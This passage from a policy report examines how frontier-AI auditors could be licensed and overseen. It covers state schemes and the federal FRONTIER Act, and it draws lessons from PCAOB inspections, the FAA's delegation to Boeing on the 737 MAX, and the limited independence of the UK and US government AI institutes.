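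Weil describes a multiyear pilot in Connecticut that allows the state's consumer-protection department to approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Virginia has not approved any yet. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

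| Scheme | Stage | Who approves IVOs | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Connecticut | Pilot created by law in 2026 | Consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | Certification helps a company but does not fully shield it |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Study | Undecided | Undecided |
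| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | IVOs are immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe |

Connecticut's cap of five independent verification organizations (IVOs) would make it easier for officials to know each one well. It could also make officials reluctant to remove one, since that might leave companies with only four choices, some of them busy.

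### The federal FRONTIER Act

The most detailed scheme for licensing IVOs is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office shows that the July text would have replaced state rules on frontier audits, such as Illinois's. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place.

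Under the July text, a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must keep a licensed IVO engaged at all times. The IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally, and reports at least every six months. Smaller frontier developers that spend at least $1 billion must have a yearly compliance audit, but the auditor does not need a licence.

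To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan listing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors. Before granting it, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. An auditor loses its licence if it stops being independent, departs seriously from its plan, or lets its methods become obsolete.

An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report faults in writing. It may also encourage them to fill reports with minor recommendations in case one later protects their licence, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

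The standard is hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO has to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic. Before a disaster, an official would struggle to prove that an IVO had made this comparison badly.

The bill lets officials check an IVO's work. The IVO sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first, as developers can in Illinois. Officials can ask for the unredacted report and supporting materials, and can order a new assessment to see whether someone else reaches the same result. But the bill sets no timetable for these checks, and busy officials might not check until something has gone wrong.

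The bill would also shield IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Insurers might refuse to cover IVOs without some protection of this kind, but the immunity would weaken a deterrent that financial auditors face. For the invented audit firm in the earlier example, honesty became cheaper than dishonesty once the chance of exposure passed 6%. If half of the firm's $20 million loss came from lawsuits that the bill would bar, that threshold would rise to 12%.

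### How inspectors check financial auditors

American accounting firms used to review one another. In late 2001 Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls, leaving out the Enron audit, and found that they gave reasonable assurance of good work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies, in place of these peer reviews.

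The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They concentrate on difficult parts of each audit, such as how the company counted its revenue, reading the auditor's working papers and questioning the people who did the work.

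The public part of an inspection report describes audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls confidential for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors may choose an auditor without knowing about its weaknesses.

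In 2024, inspectors still found that 39% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence in at least one important respect, down from 46% in 2023. At the American firms of the four largest networks, the rate was 20%, down from 26%. An auditor can fail to check a figure that happens to be right, so these findings don't mean that the companies' accounts were false. Inspectors also look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the findings do show that licensed, experienced auditors often do unsupported work even when they know inspectors may review it.

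Several studies suggest that inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused it access. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but the gap between the two groups of auditors did not exist before inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the inspection regime covered their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

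Inspection also drives some auditors away. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. They tended to be worse than the auditors that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor. AI auditing has far fewer firms, so a regulator would have to check whether inspections were driving out careless auditors or just small ones.

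The system has had serious failures too. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a registered audit firm whose deficient work had gone into more than 1,500 company filings over two and a half years. The firm had made up records of meetings and reviews that never happened. In an earlier case, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. KPMG also obtained further lists of the audits that inspectors would examine, and its staff reviewed their work on those audits again. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

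Inspecting a sample of audits can miss bad ones even when the firm doesn't know which will be picked. If a firm has done 50 audits of hiring tools, ten of them badly, an inspector who picks five at random has about a 31% chance of seeing only good ones. Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could inspect every audit every year. But the regulator would need inspectors who understand the tests, and they would come from the same small pool as the auditors and the developers' staff. A rule against inspectors negotiating jobs with the firms they inspect would be worth having from the start.

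The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, so audit firms can't punish it by withholding fees, but politicians can still punish it in other ways. The SEC appoints the board and approves its budget, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 it has been able to dismiss board members without giving a reason. Three SEC chairs in a row have replaced the board's leadership. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. The SEC's chairman asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to leave that July. In early 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members, and it cut that year's budget by about 9%, to roughly $362 million.

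### When the company does the regulator's work

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FAA has a good safety record, but it has also shown how a regulator can come to depend on a company it regulates.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays and promotes its employees who do this work, but they use the FAA's authority when they approve a design. Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

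Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a result he described as catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew of this result and that none told the agency.

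The committee also published results from a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the employees with delegated authority who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused the crashes, and employees who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. Still, Boeing had a written warning about the independence of its certification staff two years before the first crash, and the FAA did not have the survey results.

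Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and assign its own specialists to advise them. It can fine company supervisors who interfere with those employees' work. The law also bars the FAA from paying its own staff bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules, which had given them a financial interest in meeting those deadlines.

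These reforms probably helped less than their sponsors had hoped. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 delegated employees, and about a third of those interviewed described problems with their independence. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still affect these employees' salaries and layoff rankings. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing final safety certificates for each new 737 MAX and 787, and it began sharing it with Boeing again in September 2025.

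An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate work to developers' employees, who include most of the people who understand frontier models. The Boeing case suggests that the regulator would then need to approve those employees itself, talk to them without their managers, and run its own surveys like Boeing's. It would also need enough specialists of its own to notice when the developers' employees were wrong.

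### The independence of government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the closest things their countries have to public inspectors of frontier models. Neither has a legal right to enter a developer's offices or demand a model, so they can test only what companies agree to show them. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the UK institute access to models before release, despite promises they had made at a summit five months earlier. Access has improved since then, but a company that disliked a report could still make later testing harder.

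The British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. The larger budget makes the British institute less dependent on developers for computing power and expertise, but no less dependent on them for access to models. Ministers said in 2024 that they would give the British institute a basis in law, but a year later they had not introduced a bill.

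Both institutes belong to departments that also promote the AI industry. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025 and announced the same day that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's department also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using the company's models in public services. There is no evidence that this affected any test, but it makes the institute look less independent.

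Political pressure has been more open in the United States. The institute's first director left in February 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the institute its present name and announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also gave it the job of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It may still test models honestly, but publishing a finding that supported the European Commission's case against an American developer would be awkward.

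In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but not necessarily independent. Under a discussion draft from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director and its standards would be voluntary.

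The FRONTIER Act would put a stronger regulator under the same secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office of Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. That line has the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary and sets no qualifications, fixed term or protection from dismissal. Yet this official would decide which IVOs were independent enough to license. The duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the office has licensed one with room for a client, so an administration that disliked the law could delay that duty by licensing none.

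Under the July text, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend the model, even without the under secretary's agreement. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A secretary who had spent the year promoting exports of that model might be slow to act. In 1974, Congress split the commission that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, partly because the two roles conflicted.

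The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a policy blueprint from OpenAI, argues that a required check before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, having the government assess models itself could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch. But if the only assessors worked for the commerce secretary, there would be no outside assessment to compare with theirs when they reached a convenient conclusion.

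The FRONTIER Act includes one check from outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry and what threatens that independence. New York's Comptroller did something similar when his staff re-examined the 32 companies that New York City had already reviewed. The GAO's remit in the bill covers the market for IVOs but does not expressly include whether the under secretary is licensing and checking them properly.
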